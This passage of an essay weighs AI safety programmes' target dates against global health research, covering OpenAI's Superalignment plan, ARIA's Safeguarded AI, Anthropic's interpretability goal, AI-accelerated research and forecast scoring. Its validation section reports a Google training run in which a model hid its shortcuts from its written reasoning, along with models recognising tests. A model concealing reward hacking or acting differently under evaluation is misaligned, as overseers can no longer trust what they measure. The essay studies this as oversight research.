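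This is a good reason to think that research on malaria was underfunded. It does not show that research was a better use of the money than clinics, which the market also fails to provide for the very poor. Gates has conceded part of Birn's case himself. In an article for *Wired*, he wrote that he had first expected to do the most good by funding basic science, but then turned to urgent problems that existing technology could solve, such as getting a 25-cent vaccine to the children who need it, according to Pacific Standard's *Do the Government's Biomedical Initiatives Ever Lead to Medical Progress?*

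Market failure also persists after the research succeeds. Sally Stansfield of the Gates Foundation told a conference in October 2003, the month the board published its list, that there was no economic incentive to develop vaccines that need no refrigeration, according to Joho the Blog's *[POPTECH] Tech and Global Health* (2003). She meant this as a reason for philanthropy to step in, but it was equally a reason to expect that no company would take over a finished prototype. Ten years later, no company took over Sievers's.

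### Three rules for a technical fix

In a December 2008 essay in *Nature*, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University asked which social problems technology is good at solving. They compared vaccination, which has improved steadily for two centuries, with the teaching of reading, where no method has proved clearly better than the others. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* lists their three rules. The technology should contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and the research should improve a standard technology that already exists.

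Two of the programme's efforts come out differently under these rules.

| Rule | Vaccines without refrigeration | Dengue mosquitoes |
|---|---|---|
| Contains most of the solution | Partly: it prevents heat damage, but a child still needs a clinic and a health worker | Yes, once the bacterium has spread |
| People can agree on whether it works | Yes for the vaccine's strength, less so for its value to a clinic | Yes, but only after large trials |
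| Improves an existing technology | Yes | Not in 2005 |

Whether heat-stable vaccines meet the first rule depends on how one states the problem. They completely solve the problem of heat spoiling vaccines, but heat is only one of many reasons children miss their basic immunisations. The board began with the missed immunisations and ended up paying for research on heat. Several teams then made good progress in the laboratory, as one would expect, since they were improving vaccines that already worked.

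The dengue project looked less promising in 2005. Nobody had yet established Wolbachia in *Aedes aegypti*, so there was no working technology to improve. Its great advantage, if it worked, was that it would require very little effort from anyone. The mosquitoes would spread the bacterium themselves, so residents would not have to visit a clinic or take a pill.

That is also the best answer to Birn and McCoy. Sarewitz and Nelson observed that American vaccination succeeds despite a "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. They argued that progress becomes much harder when people have to apply knowledge through training, incentives or new organisations. If they are right, weak health systems are a reason to look for inventions that can work without strong ones, but not to fund inventions that need a strong system, as Yager's hand-held laboratory did.

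Two cases are too few to test the rules, and Sarewitz and Nelson had vaccines in mind when they wrote them, but their advice on publicity is still useful. They wrote that nobody should advertise a research programme that does not meet the rules as likely to succeed soon. Its sponsors should describe it as "exploration of new approaches with success possible only over the long term", with a significant chance of failure. Grand Challenges came close to that standard in its 2005 project list, which described only laboratory tests of O'Neill's mosquitoes, but Varmus's hope of solving several of the challenges during the initiative did not.

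## What dates have AI safety programmes set themselves, and how have they held up?

AI safety researchers try to ensure that artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and that people can notice and correct them when they don't. Much of their work concerns future systems more capable than any human expert, which could do great harm if they pursued the wrong goals.

Unlike the founders of Grand Challenges, several AI organisations have published target dates. This makes them easier to check on, although most of the dates fall in 2027 or 2028.

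### Four years to solve superalignment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the boldest promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), posted on 5 July, announced a team that would "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Superintelligence is AI much smarter than humans, and aligning it means getting it to follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

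The companies' usual training methods rely on people to judge whether an AI system's answers are good. OpenAI expected this to stop working once systems did things people could not reliably evaluate. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and use vast computing power to have it do most of the remaining alignment work. To make sure this system was aligned, the team would train it with help from other AI systems and search it for bad behaviour. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check that its tests detected them.

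OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it might fail, but was optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort" would succeed. It appealed for help from leading machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment. Gates had similarly argued in 2005 that malaria and tuberculosis persisted because too few good scientists had worked on them.

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. According to Fortune (2024), nobody told the team whether this meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Half a dozen sources told the magazine that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget instead. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it would not grow with the company's computing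 power. If that power grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to only 2 percent of the new total.

In May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research work (Fortune, 2024). The team had lasted less than eleven of its planned 48 months.

OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the four-year goal or given it to anyone else. The 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, so the goal did not formally end with the one that closed. The company has reorganised its safety work again since then. In July 2026 it merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. (The "mission alignment" team that OpenAI disbanded in early 2026 had a different job. According to Platformer's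 *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it promoted the company's stated mission.)

Alignment is still an open problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on joining the board in September 2026 that it "remains a difficult technical problem", according to the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI wrote that month that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI systems that improve themselves and stay aligned.

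The team had less than eleven months and far less computing power than promised, so its failure to solve the problem doesn't show that four years was too short. Statisticians call a case like this censored, because the observation stopped before the outcome was known. If the problem is still unsolved in July 2027, OpenAI will have missed its goal, but nobody will have tested its forecast that a well-supplied team could do the job in four years.

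### A British programme that changed course

In early 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research, published its plan for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. By the end of the programme, ARIA meant to demonstrate "a scalable proof-of-concept in one domain", such as balancing an electricity grid or running a supply chain (The Next Web, 2024).

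The idea was that an AI system should run something important only if it came with a mathematical guarantee of safety. For a power grid, people would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system would then design a controller for the grid and produce a certificate, a compact argument that the controller meets the specification. Finding a certificate can be extremely hard, but a small trusted program can check it quickly. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper. The guarantee covers only the model, so it would not hold if the real grid behaved in a way the model left out.

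ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning, and first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, according to its archive of calls, *Safeguarded AI*. The winner was to work from the start of 2026 until the programme closed at the end of 2027. An estimated two to four applications groups would go on to a second phase with significant funding, according to a 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website.

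ARIA cancelled both of these plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why he had stopped the machine-learning competition shortly before the application deadline. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When he told two colleagues this, one suggested stopping the competition immediately.

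A few months later ARIA dropped the second phase of applications in physical systems to concentrate on cybersecurity. It had hoped to show developers a safer way of deploying powerful AI than offering it to everyone through a chat service. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make the riskiest systems openly available.

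Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had acted as his deputy without the title, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

| | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that AI can be useful under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a gatekeeper | Help society withstand AI-related risks by verifying critical software and other systems |
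| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled, and the money moved to the mathematical tools |
| Applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity first, others later |
| Result due by the end | A scalable proof of concept in one domain | "Credible proof points" on important systems |
| Budget | £59 million | £59 million |
| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

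Some of the early work has produced results. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The theory teams had the well-defined task of writing a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would describe the world and state safety requirements. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of their projects as closed and others as still active. In May 2026, Ammann still described the definition as something the programme aimed to deliver.

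Gates expected results too early, but Dalrymple underestimated how fast other people's AI would improve, and part of his programme became unnecessary before it began. Stopping then probably saved ARIA from spending £18 million on something companies were about to produce anyway. The Gates Foundation made a similar decision about heat-stable vaccines only in about 2010, after it had paid for most of the research.

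The change also made the programme harder to judge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, software that controls traffic between computer networks, with a proof that it works correctly. A proven firewall would be useful, but it would be a smaller advance than a proven AI controller for a power grid. ARIA is also funding teams to attack the systems that others verify, which is a demanding test. But the American military's research agency had shown about a decade earlier that verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand determined attacks. Its programme was slow and expensive, so ARIA's contribution would be to do the same thing faster and on a larger scale.

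Ammann writes that the team will be "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". That is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but a programme that keeps changing its target is unlikely to miss it. She also expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. The Grand Challenges grants also relied on others to continue the work, and the companies and funders that were supposed to take over often did not.

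### Detecting most model problems by 2027

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a goal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Engineers train a model on examples rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result is an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read directly. If researchers could work out what those numbers do, they might find a dangerous tendency before it showed in the model's behaviour.

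Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal to "reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027", according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025). In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that nobody could stop AI progress but that people could influence the order in which things are built, and he wanted interpretability to come before very powerful AI. He said that Anthropic had made early breakthroughs in tracing how models reach their answers, but that much more research was needed. The company does not appear to have published a separate budget for the goal.

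"By 2027" could mean by the start of that year, which is less than four weeks away, or by its end. The goal is not yet due on either reading, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced meeting it.

The harder part is deciding what "most" means, because the share of a model's problems that researchers detect depends on how many they miss, and nobody has a list of those. Researchers could plant problems in a model and ask a separate team to find them, much as OpenAI's Superalignment plan proposed. If the team found 15 out of 20, the detection rate would be 75 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 51 to 91 percent, so the result would only just support the word "most".

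Even in a larger test, planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. A future model might also hide its problems in ways no tester thought of. Anthropic could therefore meet the goal on a fair test in 2027 and still be unable to give much assurance about a new kind of model in 2028.

### Sixty grants without a deadline

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, chose not to set a date for its Alignment Project. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (30 July 2025) introduced it as a fund of over £15 million. According to the UK government, the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

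Grants are worth up to £1 million and average about £450,000. The Grand Challenges projects received about $10 million each, although a laboratory that works with mosquitoes or human volunteers has costs that an alignment researcher does not.

In its launch announcement, the UK government promised to "drive breakthrough progress" and to help AI safety "keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said in the announcement that progress was not happening fast enough. The institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for applicants to choose between. One is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and the other is how to design systems that don't attempt them.

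These are much broader than the roadblocks that Varmus's board looked for, and nobody could identify the point at which a grantee had answered one. "Keep pace" is slightly more definite, since safety research could visibly fall behind, but the institute would need a way to measure both that research and the progress it is meant to match. Perhaps broad aims are the honest way to describe exploratory research, but they are also very hard to fail at. In a few years the institute may be asking, as Varmus was in 2014, whether its programme had been a success, with no agreed way to tell.

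The only date attached to the project was an administrative one, summer 2026, when the institute expected to reopen applications. It is unclear whether it did so on time. The first projects had been running for less than a year by December 2026, so it is too early to expect much from them.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI also set dates for what its AI systems would be able to do. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named March 2028 for the second, a date The Information found strikingly specific.

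On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

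Heavy use does not show that the agents did the work well. OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates had generally risen from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The analysis also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

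Later figures cover work that the agents finished without help. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In March the shares were 23 and 13 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

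A month after OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the tasks that would fill most of a working day, and the definition mentions tasks of several days. But the definition also says "under human direction", and a human intern needs plenty of help too, so the claim seems reasonable. However, OpenAI does not appear to have said in advance what share of tasks an intern had to complete, and it judged the result itself.

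The 2028 goal is much harder. It calls for a system that could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced. By November there were signs of change. Staff told the company that its coding agent had helped generate key insights for its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, though they still credited people with the ideas behind the previous model.

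The 2028 goal is also connected to the Superalignment plan, which depended on building an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". If the company still hopes to solve alignment this way, it now expects to have the tool in March 2028, eight months after its promised deadline for solving the problem.

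### Which of these goals can anyone score?

| Goal | Due | Position in December 2026 | Clear enough to score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Team ended in May 2024; date not yet due | Partly: there is a test, but it depends on persuading experts |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of its 2023 computing power for alignment | Spread over four years to July 2027 | Not honoured while the team existed, according to its sources | No: nobody defined how to count it |
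| ARIA: a proof of concept in one domain | End of 2027 | Goal changed in 2025 and 2026; date not yet due | Yes as first stated, less so now |
| Anthropic: interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | Not yet due | Not without an agreed list of problems |
| UK AI Security Institute: faster progress on alignment | None | First grants made in February 2026 | No |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by the company's own measurements | Partly: the date was clear, the pass mark was not |
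| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due | Partly: there is a description but no pass mark |

None of the main goals has missed its date, but only one of the dates has arrived, so this is weak evidence of good forecasting. In 2008, Gates's hope of several heat-stable vaccines by 2010 had not yet missed its date either. Three of the safety goals are due in 2027, so there will be much more evidence by the end of that year.

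OpenAI's alignment goal has the strictest test in the table. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would not count the problem as solved until its evidence had persuaded other researchers in machine learning and AI safety. This leaves the decision to outsiders, many of whom work for competitors or criticise the company. Failure would be easy to see, but success would be harder to establish because experts would probably disagree for years about whether the evidence was good enough.

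OpenAI met a capability goal and closed a safety team, but the two goals are too different to show that AI companies in general keep their dates for capabilities and not for safety. When OpenAI announced the intern in the livestream, it was due in less than a year, and the company could already see how quickly its agents were improving. The alignment goal was set four years ahead and needed breakthroughs that nobody had made. Success is also harder to show for alignment. A company can show that an agent completes a task by having it do the task, but to show that a system much smarter than its makers will never turn against them, it has to rule out failures that it may not be able to imagine.

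## Which of these delays apply to AI safety research, and how should a programme set its dates?

About 85 percent of the dengue project's total time will have come after its central discovery, in trials, permissions and fundraising. AI safety researchers can skip several of those steps, but they have great difficulty finding out whether a method has worked, which was fairly straightforward for dengue.

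The table shows how an idea moves from first insight to everyday use in both fields. Validation means showing that a method works on the systems and in the conditions where people will rely on it, as the Yogyakarta trial did for the mosquitoes.

| Stage | Global health | AI safety | Time needed in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Hard to predict | Hard to predict, though AI can now run many of the experiments | Probably shorter |
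| Proof of concept | Months or years for each attempt | Often days or weeks for each attempt | Much shorter |
| Validation | Large trials with an agreed outcome, such as dengue cases | No agreed outcome, and the model may be out of date by the end | Possibly longer |
| Approval | Regulators, ethics committees, WHO | Mostly the developer's own rules | Shorter |
| Production | Factories and insectaries | Copying software | Almost none |
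| Adoption | Ministries, health workers, residents | A few companies | Anything from weeks to never |

AI safety research saves the most time at proof of concept. Dale had to wait 22 to 30 months for each new version of his banana to bear fruit, while a researcher testing whether a new training method makes a small model more honest can often find out within days and try something else the same week. There is almost no production stage, although a safety check that runs every time someone uses a model adds permanently to the computing bill.

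Safety methods can take months or years to reach products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that an AI system could learn from people's comparisons of its behaviour. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained with a version of this method, in late 2022. Anthropic described a way of training models on written principles in December 2022 and released the first Claude models to use it about three months later. These companies could use the methods they developed, but an academic with a government grant has to persuade a company to adopt one, which will be harder if the method makes the product slower or less useful.

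AI companies do sometimes slow their work to improve safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both reported slowing part of their training in 2026 after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

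The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

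By contrast, Google had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress a few weeks earlier, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed its new model's unusually good results to more computing power and organisational investment.

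On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements can both be true, because AI may do much of the work that keeps progress on its old trend without pushing it above that trend, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence because it gives measurements.

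AI agents help with some tasks more than others. In OpenAI's November figures, its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Discovery may be gaining less from AI than routine work is. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. The test covered only one technique, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

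### Why doubling the pace takes far more than double the work

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up individual researchers much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Call the yearly growth from computing power *c* and the growth from methods *m*. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, growth from methods has to rise from *m* to

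2(*c* + *m*) − *c* = 2*m* + *c*

which is 2 + *c*/*m* times its old rate. If *c* is between half of *m* and equal to *m*, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. This gives a range of four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each new method is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

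On these assumptions, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress. The same arithmetic applies to safety research, though the bottlenecks may be different.

### Does safety research gain as much?

Some safety work needs little computing power, so it could gain more from extra labour than capability research does. If labour counts for four-fifths of the result instead of half, ten times the labour multiplies output by 6.3 instead of 3.2.

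But other safety work may depend more on human judgement. A safety project might take 100 days, with 60 spent on programming and experiments and 40 on deciding what would count as evidence and persuading other people. If AI did the programming and experiments ten times as fast, the project would still take 46 days. A 100-day capability project with 90 days of programming and experiments would take 19.

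There is little direct evidence about which picture is right. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thought it unclear how well the findings applied to more complex work. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an unsigned summary of one researcher's tests, reports that AI systems completed months' worth of easily checked software work but showed poor judgement in attempts to automate safety research. This is weak evidence because the summary is anonymous, but the pattern fits OpenAI's uneven results.

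METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic stopped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's safety researchers have as much access to its AI agents as their colleagues do.

Researchers outside the AI companies have to pay for their agents. According to Udinmwen, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000. At the median rate, an average grant from the British Alignment Project, about £450,000, would cover one person's AI use for roughly a working year, with nothing left for a salary.

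In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. AI seems to speed up the work that is easiest to check the most, and capability research has more of that work than safety research.

### Validation without a case count

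In Yogyakarta everyone agreed that fewer dengue cases meant success, but alignment research has no agreed measure like this. According to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and when a company reports good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the model to do well on the tests.

A simple count can mislead a safety team. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts acted by mistake on the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A team that counted only the shortcuts discussed openly would have reported a large improvement.

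Even a careful validation leaves a lot of doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument draws partly on Anthropic not having seen this in earlier models, and partly on experiments in which the company deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Such sudden changes would make good experience with earlier models a poor guide to the next one.

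METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

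The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. More access might have left them more or less worried. Either way, a safety argument that depends on a model's limits no longer holds once the model improves. By contrast, O'Neill's team could spend three years on its trial because the wMel bacterium changed little between 2017 and 2020.

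Anthropic assessed the models it had on 15 July, and METR's review appeared 14 weeks later. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would have improved in those weeks by about as much as they used to in six months. They are also getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in METR's own tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

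Clear numerical thresholds help less than one might hope. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in the public version of an August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

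According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic wrote, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. A safety programme that uses a single number as its pass mark can expect the same kind of argument whenever a result falls close to that number.

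### A deadline example

Delays matter more in AI safety than in most medical research, because a late vaccine still saves lives, while a safety method that arrives after the systems it was meant to control may be useless.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose developers will need a safety method at some date between 2 and 10 years from now, with every date equally likely. A project that takes *t* years from start to use, where *t* is between 2 and 10, arrives in time with probability (10 − *t*)/8. The last two rows of the table assume that AI progress also brings the deadline forward, to between 1 and 5 years from now.

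| Case | Research (years) | Adoption (years) | Deadline (years away) | Chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 3 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 75% |
| Everything takes twice as long | 6 | 2 | 2 to 10 | 25% |
| AI halves the research time | 1.5 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 94% |
| AI halves the research time and the time to the deadline | 1.5 | 1 | 1 to 5 | 63% |
| AI halves only the time to the deadline | 3 | 1 | 1 to 5 | 25% |

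Taking twice as long as planned is a smaller error than Gates's, but it still cuts the chance of success by two-thirds.

AI that speeds up safety research probably also brings the deadline closer. If only the research speeds up, the project is very likely to be in time. If the research time and the time to the deadline both halve, the chance of being in time drops from 75 to 63 percent, because adoption still takes a year. Cutting adoption to three months would raise it to 81 percent. If the time to the deadline halves but safety research gets no faster, the chance is only 25 percent, the same as if the project took twice as long with the deadline unchanged.

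### Setting and scoring the dates

A programme should set separate dates for proof of concept, validation and adoption. Gates's hope of saving lives by 2010 combined all three. If he had given each its own date, people could have seen in 2008 that O'Neill's laboratory work was going well, and asked when a trial would begin. Because researchers do not control adoption, the programme should publish the adoption date as a forecast rather than a promise, and name the company whose decision it depends on.

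Each date should be a range based on how long similar past projects took. For instance, a programme might give a 25 percent chance of validation by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. A weakness of this method is that AI safety has few finished projects to learn from, and those date from when research was slower. Companies adopted one of the two training methods after about five years and the other after about three months, so these cases do not narrow the range much.

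The programme can still look up how long some stages take, such as a company's test of an outside method or an independent review. It should shorten its estimates only for the stages that AI has measurably sped up. Halving every estimate because coding is faster would resemble Gates's mistake, which several scientists attributed to his background in software.

Programmes should also publish their forecasts and score them. One simple measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a team gives itself a 90 percent chance of reaching a result by December and misses the date, it scores 0.81. A forecast of 40 percent for the same result would have scored 0.16.

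Forecasts can also underestimate the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times, though 1.3 was just within the range it considered plausible. Because Greenblatt had a specific range in mind, the size and direction of the error are easy to see.

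Scoring might tempt teams to give overly cautious forecasts, but the Brier score penalises excess caution too. A team that forecasts a 20 percent chance of success and then succeeds scores 0.64, where 0 is perfect. Companies may have a better reason to refuse to publish forecasts, which can reveal their research to competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. Companies could leave their forecasts with an outside evaluator and publish them after the forecast date.

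### Asking the users and holding back money

Before issuing a call, a funder should ask the engineers who would use the result what requirements it must meet. The Gates Foundation learned only after years of research that one heat-stable vaccine does not let a clinic give up its refrigerator. An AI safety programme might make a similar mistake by funding a monitor for AI agents that raises too many false alarms to be practical. If the agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, reviewing the 10,000 false alarms at two minutes each would take 333 hours of work a day.

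Companies may ask for whatever improves their products, or may not know what they need for systems they haven't built yet. A funder can limit these risks by asking them about practical constraints, such as cost, delay and false alarms, and leaving the choice of problem to people with no commercial interest in it.

Stage gates can come much closer together than in medicine, perhaps every six months, because experiments are quick. At least one gate should require a team to show who would use its method. But gates favour work that produces measurable results on today's models. A strict gate might also have ended Young's tuberculosis project when the project found no drug, although its discovery that lesions differ proved useful to others. Teams should therefore be able to pass by showing convincingly that their original plan was wrong.

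Funders should keep some money for the projects that succeed. With £30 million, a programme could make forty first grants of £500,000 and keep £10 million to give five of those projects another £2 million each. The reserve would otherwise fund twenty more first grants, which is a real loss if good ideas are going unfunded. But work on Sievers's powder stopped for lack of about $3 million after the programme had spent far more on it, and validation in AI safety may also cost more than the first experiment. If few projects earn a second grant, the programme can spend the reserve on new ones after a fixed date.

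A programme should also combine projects that could finish within a year or two with some that need much longer. A small programme that does this may have too little money for either. Several funders could then divide the work, as long as each knows what the others are supporting.

### If powerful AI comes soon, is slow research pointless?

Many people in the field would object to the longer projects in particular, because an eight-year grant looks absurd on some forecasts of AI progress. Cotra says that if METR's estimate is right and the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes another extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

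The reply depends on how sure one is about the timetable. The deadline example could instead give a 70 percent chance that developers need the method within two years, with every date in those two years equally likely. The other 30 percent would cover the period from 2 to 10 years, as before.

| Length of project, including adoption | Chance of arriving in time, original example | Chance with short timelines |
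|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 65% |
| 4 years | 75% | 22.5% |
| 8 years | 25% | 7.5% |

The objection is largely right, since the eight-year project now has less than a 10% chance of finishing in time. But short timelines reduce the four-year project's chance by the same proportion, so it is still three times as likely to finish in time as the eight-year one. Someone who expects powerful AI very soon should therefore move money to work that can finish within months, but has no new reason to prefer four-year projects to eight-year ones. Per pound spent, the eight-year project would have to be worth almost nine times as much as the one-year project to be the better choice. A few eight-year projects may be worth that much, if they address a problem that no quick method can solve.

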